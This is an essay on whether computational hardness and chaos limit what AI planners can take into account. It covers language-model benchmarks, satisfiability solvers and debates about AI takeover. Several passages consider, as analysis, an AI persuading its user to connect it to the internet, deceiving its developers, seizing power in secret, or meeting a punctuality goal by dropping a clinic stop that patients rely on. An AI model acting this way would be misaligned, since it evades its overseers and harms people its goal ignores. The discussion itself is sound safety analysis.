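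### Tests with irrelevant material

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a test. The model plays a city guide, and a visitor wants to go to the library. The model gets a list of ten facts and has to say which affect the route and which it can ignore. The facts include a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, a shopping mall giving away ice cream, and mimosa in bloom in a park.

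Then there is construction on the way, the path near the café is closed, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterward. The café was irrelevant before, but now it helps to locate the closed path, and the train delays matter too. This illustrates Fodor's point that relevance depends on everything else one knows.

Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models, without example answers, and scored each response from 0 to 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. The four commercial models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other nine were small open models with roughly one to four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the small models' results varied.

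This is decent evidence that large models could already choose sensibly on typical inputs in 2025, but not that they had solved the frame problem. The prompt lists ten facts with a warning that some of them may not matter, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant ones among everything it knows. The list explicitly includes the one rare and dangerous fact, that the building is unstable. There were also only five trials, and even a model that did perfectly in all five could, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as 45%.

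Other researchers have added irrelevant material to tasks that models could otherwise do. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple inserted irrelevant remarks into school math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this reduced accuracy by as much as 65%.

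The mistake makes sense if models learn expected relevance. Almost every school math problem requires using all the numbers it gives, so a model trained on such problems learns that the numbers in a problem are relevant. That rule is sound for the usual problems but fails on the unusual ones the researchers wrote.

Models also had trouble with long texts. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle, the model did worse than with no documents.

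All of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced several times. As Fortnow and Quanta Magazine reported in late 2026, AI companies have used newer models to refute the exponential time hypothesis and to prove that VP and VNP differ. Finding such proofs requires picking a few useful ideas out of an enormous body of mathematics, so the same models are unlikely to still be misled by an irrelevant detail about small kiwis. But mathematicians can check a finished proof and reject it if it leaves out something essential. When someone plans a trip or a policy, there is often no check that would reveal a missing consideration before it is too late.

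### Facts that rarely matter but decide the outcome

A few experiments come closer to testing whether learned relevance is reliable when a single omission can ruin the result. In one, Canonaco and colleagues used GPT-5 to prune planning tasks. GPT-5 was evidently good at identifying what usually doesn't matter, but after its pruning the planner failed on about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Some of these failures may have had causes other than a missing object, and newer models may do better.

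The game of Nim gives a cleaner example, though not with a language model. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has a complete solution. If the size of each heap is written as a sum of different powers of two, the player to move is losing, against perfect play, exactly when every power appears an even number of times across the heaps. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 2 + 1, 4, and 4 + 1. The 4 and the 1 each appear twice but the 2 appears only once, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3.

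In Nim, every heap is relevant in every position. Changing the size of any one heap in a losing position, even by a single counter, makes it winning. This is the same kind of rule as the one about the woman's lateness. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* reports on work by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis with systems that learn Nim by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. These systems became competitive but still missed the best move in many positions.

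A language model can apply the solution to Nim without having to discover it through play, because the solution is in many books. This supports Rothschild's view of what language contributes, but the model has this advantage only where someone has already found the rule and written it down.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual aim of machine learning, which is a low average error on inputs like those in the training data. It argues that general intelligence needs exact learning, which aims for the right answer on every input. Its evidence that leading models regularly fail at easy deductions is out of date, but the distinction is still useful, because a system with a very low average error can consistently fail in exactly the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

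Kwisthout's proof rules out a fast method that is right about every formula, so it is unreasonable to expect exact answers about relevance in general. It is reasonable to expect them for restricted problems that have fast exact methods, such as safe pruning or d-separation, and a language model can run a program for those. But the program can't guarantee that the task description or the network included everything that mattered.

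Testing can provide some assurance, but it requires many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a model overlooks a decisive fact at most once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need about 3,000 independent test cases with no misses. They would also have to think of the decisive fact in each case themselves, so the tests would leave out facts that nobody thinks of in advance.

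## What more computing power changes

A million times more computing power helps a great deal with some problems and very little with others, depending on how fast the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem, n. The table compares a computer that can run a trillion steps with one that can run a million times as many.

| Steps needed | Largest n with $10^{12}$ steps | Largest n with $10^{18}$ steps | Gain |
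|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{18}$ | × 1,000,000 |
| $n^3$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | × 100 |
| $1.1^n$ | about 290 | about 435 | + 145 |
| $2^n$ | about 40 | about 60 | + 20 |

When the number of steps grows exponentially with the problem size n, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the largest solvable n. A better method can raise that limit far more. On the same computer, replacing a method that takes $2^n$ steps with one that takes $1.1^n$ raises it from 40 to 290.

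In the Minecraft-like planning tasks that Allen and colleagues designed, going from 15 agents to 20 multiplied the search time by 45, even after pruning. If that rate continued, a computer a million times faster could handle only 18 more agents in the same time.

Sampling for relevant variables seems to gain more from extra computing power, since a million times as many samples will reveal variables that matter a millionth as often. But if a fact matters only when several other independent facts are all true, each with a 50% chance of being true, then every added condition halves how often the fact matters. A million times as many samples therefore allows for only about 20 more conditions.

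### Does complexity limit intelligence?

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, has used this kind of arithmetic to argue that AI will not improve itself explosively. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued more generally that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so the people who work on them will never run out of work.

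The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers Naam that an AI could easily beat 70% by copying itself. He then sets out the general argument in premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
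4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern thinks all five are questionable or false. He points out, against the first, that hardness proofs apply to methods that solve every possible input exactly, and most real tasks require less. For example, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

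Complexity theorists' argument about the limits of approximation became stronger in October 2026, when an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method on many optimization problems. Thagard's coherence problem is one of them, so unless P = NP, no tractable method can guarantee noticeably more than the 87.8% that Goemans and Williamson achieved.

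But this limits only what a method can guarantee in advance for every input. Nobody had such a guarantee for the world tour. The researchers found a good tour and then separately calculated that no tour could be much shorter. A planner can often do the same, and the only luck it needs is that its problem isn't one of the hard cases.

Gwern also suggests changing the problem, which is an underrated way of dealing with relevance. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Similarly, if the woman with the hospital appointment spends the previous night at a hotel next to the clinic, the trams, the match and the price of copper stop mattering, and she doesn't have to work out whether any of them were relevant. However, she has to think of this solution and pay for the hotel.

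### Constant factors and small advantages

Gwern disputes the third premise, arguing that complexity classes leave out differences in speed between particular machines or programs, which can be enormous. A better complexity class can even be worthless in practice. OpenAI's results in October included a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use all the time. It replaces a factor of log n in the running time with roughly $(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. For a billion data points, this would save about a third of a trillionth of the work, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

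Gwern also argues that an agent can acquire more computers. This is the weakest of Gwern's points if the computation needed for $n$ variables grows like $2^n$, because each additional variable then doubles the hardware required, and going from 40 variables to 60 is roughly the slight improvement that Naam had in mind. The point is much stronger if the computation grows like $1.1^n$ or $n^3$.

His reply to the last two premises is the most convincing. In a competition, a small advantage can settle the result. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen reached a peak rating of 2882, and the best chess program of 2016 was rated 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

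$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94$$

per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, the program would win 94% of games but 99.8% of best-of-five matches. (In reality many would be draws, which count as half a point.) Neither player comes anywhere near solving chess. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about robots and people: to defeat us, the robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.

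Computational complexity has some practical bearing on the limits of AI and human capabilities, though *10 quick takes about AGI* holds that it has none. Cryptographers, for example, rely on exponential growth when they choose the length of their keys. If an attacker can only try keys one by one, a millionfold increase in computing power lets them break keys that are 20 bits longer, and the defender can add 20 bits with very little extra computation. An attacker who finds a mathematical weakness in the cipher can do much better, but more computing power alone doesn't provide one.

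Gwern and *10 quick takes about AGI* answer that spies can read a message without breaking the cipher, by tampering with the computer before it is delivered or stealing the key. A lot of real spying works this way. But an attacker who needs physical access to a laptop has to plan very differently from one who can decode everything from a distance. The difficulty of breaking the cipher therefore still affects what the attacker can do, even if it doesn't provide much protection.

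Prediction has similar limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by 40 days at best. Gwern, following John von Neumann, proposes controlling what one can't predict. That may work for a warehouse floor, but it is harder to see how it would work for the public's reaction to a new policy.

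### How solvers handle enormous formulas

The best evidence that NP-hard problems are often easy comes from satisfiability solvers. Gwern cites a planner by Jussi Rintanen that translates planning tasks into logical formulas. One satellite-scheduling task had 989,250 possible actions, and its formula had almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without taking back a guess.

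It could do this because fixing one variable often fixes many others. In the formula for the hospital trip, for instance, the woman can't leave early, which rules out the bus. Every other conclusion there also follows from a condition with only one possibility left, so a solver doesn't need to guess. Computer scientists call these forced steps propagation, and they take very little time.

Other formulas need some guessing, but perhaps only about a few variables. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called a set of variables a "backdoor" if setting them correctly lets simple steps like these settle all the rest. They found that a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12. Twelve variables have 4,096 possible settings, which a computer can try in an instant. Solving formulas is therefore fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of a known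 backdoor.

The solver has to determine which 12 of the 6,783 variables are relevant to its search, and there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose them.

Modern solvers avoid repeating work on irrelevant guesses by learning from contradictions. Suppose a solver has guessed the answers to 50 unimportant questions, such as whether a woman will take an umbrella, and then guesses that she takes the bus. Propagating the consequences soon produces a contradiction. The solver traces it back, finds that the umbrella and the other earlier guesses had nothing to do with it, and records a new condition, "not the bus". Without this step, it might rediscover the same contradiction under each of the $2^{50}$ combinations of the earlier guesses, about a quadrillion times. Many solvers also give priority to variables involved in recent contradictions when choosing what to guess next. This gives them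 a rough measure of relevance that they develop during the search, without using any information about what the variables mean.

Solvers still fail on some small formulas. A random formula with three statements in each condition and a little over four conditions per variable can be too hard with only a few hundred variables. These formulas have no structure a solver can use, so one with 500 variables can be far harder than the satellite formula with 20 million.

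Solvers also fail on problems that look easy to people, such as Kwisthout's example of covering a checkerboard with two missing corners with dominoes. A standard solver reasons by combining two conditions at a time into a new one. In the early 2000s, Michael Alekhnovich, and separately Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis, proved that any proof of this kind that the dominoes can't cover the board is exponentially long. Someone who notices the colors of the squares can prove it in two sentences. A faster computer would handle only slightly wider boards, because the solver doesn't use the coloring argument that makes the problem easy. Some newer solvers use stronger rules of reasoning and find short proofs.

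### What more tokens buy

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, measured how much writing out more reasoning before answering helps language models. They gave five open-weight models twelve tasks on lists of 10 to 100 numbers. They cut off each model's reasoning at points from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer.

The score for a task is 1 minus the average accuracy over token budgets from 1,000 to 16,000, with each of the four doublings in that range counting equally. A task scores about 0.25 if a model always fails with fewer than 2,000 tokens and always succeeds with more, and about 0.5 if the threshold is 4,000 tokens.

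The difficulty computer scientists assign to a task was a poor guide to how much a model wrote. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 across models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One of the larger models used more tokens to sort a list, which is easy for a computer, than to solve subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total.

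This is understandable because a sorted list of 80 numbers is a long answer that one misplaced number ruins, while subset sum is usually easy when the numbers are small. Eighty numbers below 1,000 have fewer than 80,000 possible totals but about $10^{24}$ subsets, so on average more than $10^{19}$ subsets give each total. A model that tries a few sensible combinations will often find one that gives the target total. The experiment also barred the models from running programs, so it doesn't show how long they would take to sort a list in normal use.

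Complexity class matters more when researchers compare similar problems. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested twelve models on pairs of problems, one tractable and one NP-complete. On average, the models solved 63.8% of the tractable problems and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones, and every model did worse on the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 94.4% and 68.4%, respectively. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, solved 75.5% and 21.2%. In the one family of models where the study compared sizes, larger models did better up to a point but never closed the gap between tractable and NP-complete problems.

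*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) ranked formulas of roughly equal size and density by how hard they were for six satisfiability solvers, but the ranking didn't consistently predict which formulas the language models it tested got wrong.

### Why long answers fail suddenly

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. A program checked every answer and accepted only complete, valid solutions. Average performance fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

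GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a usable answer in nearly half of its attempts. The other models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2 and a version of Qwen Plus. On satisfiability puzzles, most models began to fail at level three, but GPT-5 Pro solved them up to level six. Almost all of the models failed at Sudoku at every level.

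Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, on the grounds that a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually. This inference is weak. They locate each model's "collapse" at the level where its accuracy drops most steeply, but every declining curve has a steepest point. A system that reasons correctly but makes occasional slips would also fail suddenly.

The Tower of Hanoi shows why. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. If each move is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is about $e^{-\varepsilon 2^N}$ (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026). The table gives the chance of a perfect solution.

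| Disks | Moves | 1 error in 100 moves | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

In each column, the model's reliability per move stays constant, yet its success rate falls from high to negligible within a few disks. Utsho and colleagues give essentially the same formula and say that it leads to a sharp collapse. Making a model a million times more reliable per move would let it handle 20 more disks, just as a millionfold increase in computing power lets a search that takes $2^n$ steps handle 20 more variables.

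Errors of this kind, however, can be remedied with much less computation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the puzzle into single moves, asked for each move several times and chose among the answers by vote. This produced more than a million correct moves in a row, although models that gave the whole solution in a single answer failed beyond five or six disks.

Voting works so well because errors shrink exponentially as the required lead grows. Suppose there are only two candidate answers for each move, each vote is wrong 1% of the time, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins with probability

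$$\frac{1}{1 + 99^k}.$$

With k = 4, the chance of an error on each move is about one in 96 million, so the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error is about 99%. This takes only a little over four votes per move. Without voting, the chance of finishing without an error would be effectively zero.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for slips of attention but not for judgments of relevance. If every copy of a model overlooks the price of copper, voting won't correct the error. Someone also has to divide the task into steps and decide what information each step needs. This is easy for the Tower of Hanoi because the rules are known and only the positions of the disks matter.

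None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra. Since GPT-5 Pro failed so much later than the older models, the levels at which models fail are probably already out of date. The formula for compounding errors still holds, but it doesn't determine how small the error rate can get.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good test of what a sense of relevance can do, because finding a proof is hard in general but checking one is easy. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is in NP, if running time is measured relative to that length.

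Finding short proofs is also NP-hard, because a fast way to do it would be a fast way to solve satisfiability. For any formula ψ, consider the statement "some setting of the variables makes ψ true". If ψ is satisfiable, the statement has a short proof, which gives such a setting and evaluates ψ on it. If ψ is not satisfiable, the statement is false and has no proof.

A blind search for proofs is hopeless. If a proof has 100 steps and there are 30 plausible ways to continue at each step, there are about $5 \times 10^{147}$ candidates, and a millionfold increase in computing extends the search by only four steps. But if a mathematician or a model can judge relevance well enough to narrow the choice to an average of 1.1 continuations per step, there are about 14,000 candidates, and the same increase in computing extends the search by 145 steps. So the value of more computing depends on how well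 the searcher can already tell what is relevant.

In August 2026, an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it.

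The model had received about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). These runs used far too little computing for anything like a blind search. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, which are harder to find by trying cases.

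This counts against Myhrvold's prediction, at least in its simple form. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, some of them for decades, and NP-hardness did not prevent the model's results. NP-hardness applies to the task of finding every short proof, and the model didn't come close to doing that, leaving more than 3,600 problems without a solution or any progress worth publishing.

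The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture evidently found the ideas the proof needed, but it was much worse at identifying which earlier work a reader would need. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof uses a bizarre new construction instead of the ones experts had expected to need. She also complained that the paper's citations are often irrelevant.

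It is hard to say how many of the remaining problems more computing would solve. At the rate Leech and colleagues estimate, a millionfold increase would cost between $100 million and $1 billion per problem. If the model still has to try many continuations at each step, that increase would let it search only a few steps further. OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't yet tell how many dead ends it explored.

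## Whether the limits confine what an AI planner takes into account

If an AI planner can't determine relevance in general, one might expect it to leave large parts of the world out of account, however capable it becomes. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, finds this kind of thought reassuring. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he complains that people who fear a superintelligent AI imagine it with godlike computing powers, when intractable problems would limit it just as they limit people. He would also like developers to build obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do for spies.

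The comparison with cryptography holds for obstacles that someone builds on purpose. Cryptographers choose a problem so that almost every random key gives a hard instance of it. The problems a planner meets in the world aren't selected this way, and many of them are easy even when the general problem is NP-hard.

Adams doesn't say what the box would keep an AI from thinking about. Applied to relevance determination, the idea might become this argument:

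1. A planner can deliberately steer only what it represents in its world model.
2. It can't determine in general what is relevant to its goal.
3. It therefore has to use restricted heuristics to choose what to represent.
4. Its scope therefore stays restricted.

If this argument were sound, its conclusion would be welcome. An AI that schedules trams, for example, might never take into account that the city council plans to replace it.

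### Four things that hardness could limit

The premise about steering is nearly true by definition, but it excludes less than it seems to. A planner that sells tram tickets may have no variable for football. If it detects that sales jump on certain Saturdays and schedules extra trams, it is still responding to football matches. It can also add a variable for football later if it can look things up.

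The premise about relevance is true if P ≠ NP and "in general" means "on every possible input".

"Restricted" can mean that a heuristic makes mistakes or that it only ever considers certain subjects. The hardness of determining relevance implies that a fast heuristic makes mistakes, but not that it ignores whole subjects, which the conclusion about scope requires. A planner that chose its facts at random would be useless, but it would be fast and could consider any subject, so a method can be tractable without being narrow.

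It helps to separate four things that might be limited:

| What might be limited | Example from the hospital trip | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The planner wrongly decides that the match doesn't matter | Hardness proofs |
| Optimality | It finds a way to the clinic, but not the quickest | Hardness proofs |
| Number of facts considered at once | It can't weigh 10,000 facts together | The planner's time and memory |
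| Subjects the facts may come from | It can never consider the price of copper | Some further feature of the planner |

The proofs concern the difficulty of correctly deciding what is relevant and of finding a shortest plan. They don't determine how many facts a planner can consider at once, which depends on its computing budget. Hardness does explain why a bigger budget may raise that number only slightly.

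The argument needs another premise to cover subjects, such as that the planner draws on the same few subjects whatever its goal. That is true of Fodor's modules. A developer could make it true of an AI by giving it access only to tram data. Training could make it true by accident, if a model never learned to connect metal prices with anything else. But someone would have to examine a particular planner to establish that the premise holds for it.

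### A planner with room for 150 items

Suppose a planner stores 60,000 items of information but can reason about only 150 at a time. When it gets a goal, it quickly scores every item for expected relevance and loads the 150 that score highest. The table shows what it might load for two goals.

| Subject | Get to the clinic | Hold a cake sale |
|---|---|---|
| Trams, buses and roads | 80 | 10 |
| Appointments and opening hours | 40 | 15 |
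| Football fixtures | 20 | 5 |
| Metal prices and theft | 10 | 0 |
| Baking | 0 | 90 |
| Food safety rules | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 150 |

For either goal, the planner ignores 99.75% of what it has stored. But there are about $10^{454}$ ways to choose 150 items out of 60,000, and the planner can use any of these selections for a new goal. If the selections never overlapped, 400 goals would use every item once. If the planner selected items at random for each goal, it would take about 1,200 goals to use 95% of them. Real goals overlap far more than random selections do, so coverage would grow more slowly, but the planner could still use any item for some future goal.

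Suppose a second planner stores the same 60,000 items but can load only the 150 in one file about transport. It considers the same number of facts at once as the first planner, and the same hardness proofs apply to both. Only the second is confined, because somebody restricted its access.

The planner that can load any fact will still sometimes miss one that matters. If it misses each such fact 2% of the time, independently, a plan that depends on 5 facts will have all of them 90% of the time, but a plan that depends on 50 will have all of them only 36% of the time. This limits how complicated its plans can be. It would limit which subjects they can take into account only if the planner kept missing facts about the same subjects.

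A single plan can also draw on more than 150 items if the planner works in stages. It can work out the tram ride, keep the result, clear the rest of its memory and load the items it needs for the clinic. With 20 such stages, it could use up to 3,000 items. This works as long as the planner doesn't have to consider facts from different stages together.

### A better case for confinement

That last condition leads to a better argument, based on the structure of the world instead of the claim about subjects. Planning is tractable where only a few variables interact at a time. For a row of 1,000 variables, the window method takes about a million steps when conditions span ten variables, but about $10^{21}$ when they span 60. An AI might therefore plan well only in those parts of the world that can be split into small pieces, and politics or a whole economy might not be among them.

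Adams doesn't discuss how many variables interact, although his claim about natural obstacles depends heavily on it. A planner limited by the number of interacting variables would have trouble with some problems in every field, but could still combine facts from many fields in one plan. The chain from copper prices to a missed appointment runs through several subjects, but each link joins only two variables. A random formula has no subject matter and can still be too hard for the best solvers.

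*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that the advantage of superior information processing shrinks the further ahead one plans. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away, neither does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, where many unpredictable people interact, so they think an AI would have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive.

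They add that long-term planning is hard to train. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step risks a dead end, the share of attempts that earn a reward shrinks exponentially with H. With a 5% risk per step, about 0.6% of attempts survive 100 steps, and about 0.0035% survive 200. A game program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which a company can't do.

Their evidence comes from test scores in the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) offers another explanation, that companies trade off intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 above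 average for chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249 and 0.85 for those with more. One wouldn't expect this if running something larger and more unpredictable made intelligence less useful.

### Twelve bounces

The strongest support for the argument about time comes from chaotic systems, where one can calculate how soon prediction fails. Heninger (2023) does this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for a simplified table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks.

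Let R be the radius of a disk and L the gap between two disks. Suppose the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player expected. Because the disk is curved, it hits the surface at a different angle and leaves in a different direction. The direction is off by at least twice the original error divided by R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, this has grown to

$$\text{new error} \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R} \times \text{old error}.$$

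If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm between them, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. A player who could aim to within the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ meters, would be off by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might miss the disk. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more precisely than that.

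A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict about three bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add only eight or nine bounces.

So some plans are impossible for any planner. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI locked in a box that says something to slightly change its user's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building weapons. Chaos makes this story ridiculous because something unpredictable would happen somewhere along the chain. Chaos does not rule out simpler plans, such as persuading the user to connect the AI to the internet.

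### Why people get so far with the same limits

Every limit described so far applies to people too, as Adams half concedes when he writes that AIs would find themselves boxed in "just as we find ourselves". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if a superintelligence were impossible because planning needs prediction and chaos defeats prediction, the same argument would prove that humans can't exist. People can't determine relevance in general, but they still run airlines and wage world wars, so the limits don't rule out anything people have done.

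According to the essay on chaos, there is no good reason to assume that people have already discovered nearly all the predictable structure there is. That seems right for the world as a whole, though in particular fields people may be close to the limit of what can be predicted. Meteorologists, for example, can already forecast a good part of the roughly two weeks for which the weather is predictable at all.

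Rivals also have the same limits, so an AI needs only to plan better than they do. Barak and Edelman anticipate this argument, but think the relevant rival is a person who uses AI for short-term work, such as writing software and simulating the effects of decisions, while keeping the long-term decisions. Their example is a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers that competes with one run entirely by AI. AI Impacts accepts that long horizons reduce the AI's advantage, but doubts that they bring it close to zero, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. The two sides disagree about who would win, but neither argues that the AI's scope would be narrow, since both companies would have to take account of law, money, technology and their customers' moods.

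The most important reply is that a planner can use feedback instead of predicting far ahead. Heninger observes that professional pinball players don't try to predict a dozen bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and repeat. Suppose each bounce multiplies an error by five. A player who aims to within a tenth of a millimeter and then leaves the ball alone could be off by more than 6 cm after four bounces. If the player could aim again with the same precision before every bounce, the error would never exceed half a millimeter, however long the game lasted.

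Chaos even makes some systems easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. According to AI Impacts, people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust the seeding every day as new uncertainties grow.

Feedback also helps a planner learn what is relevant without having to foresee it. The woman who misses her appointment because the police closed the bridge for a football match will check the fixtures next time. An AI planner can extend its world model in the same way, and if thousands of copies share what they learn, only one has to make a mistake for all of them to learn from it.

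Feedback has to arrive in time, though, and the planner has to be able to act on it. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one reader objects that shortcuts build up uncertainty, and that nobody can know how people will react to a plan without knowing who will find out about it. Others reply that an AI could make several attempts, and would need far fewer than a person. That is true of many projects, but the limits on foresight matter most for plans that allow only one attempt. A planner trying to take power in secret, for instance, would have trouble learning from a failure that exposed it.

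### When overlooking something is dangerous

A planner that overlooks things is sometimes, but not always, safer than one that doesn't. An AI that was trying to deceive its developers might forget about a log file and get caught, like a burglar who forgets about the camera.

Dietrich and Fields, however, draw the opposite lesson from side effects such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. In their view, every practical solution to the frame problem is a heuristic that can fail unpredictably. This doesn't depend on their claim that the problem is undecidable, since a heuristic for a decidable but intractable problem also fails on some inputs.

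The examples are imperfect. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, and Alexander Fleming warned about resistance to penicillin in his Nobel lecture in 1945. For much of the time since, people knew about these side effects and went ahead anyway. A planner that could identify every relevant side effect but had no reason to care about them would have done the same.

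Whether an oversight is dangerous depends on what the planner overlooks. Suppose a tram company asks an AI to make the number 14 tram punctual. If the AI overlooks that half the drivers are on holiday, its new timetable visibly fails. If it instead overlooks the patients who get off at the clinic, and drops that stop to save two minutes, the trams run on time and the plan succeeds by the only measure the planner has.

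Feedback will correct these mistakes unequally. The planner finds out about the missing drivers the next morning, because late trams count against its goal, but it may never find out about the patients unless someone complains and the company changes the goal. As a planner gains experience, it will therefore tend to stop overlooking what its goal depends on, while still overlooking what only other people care about. So limits on working out what is relevant are poor protection against a capable planner, and weaken it mainly at the beginning.

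### How long and how open-ended agents' tasks are

Evidence from 2026 bears more on the argument about time than on the argument about subjects. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

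In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon for software tasks was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

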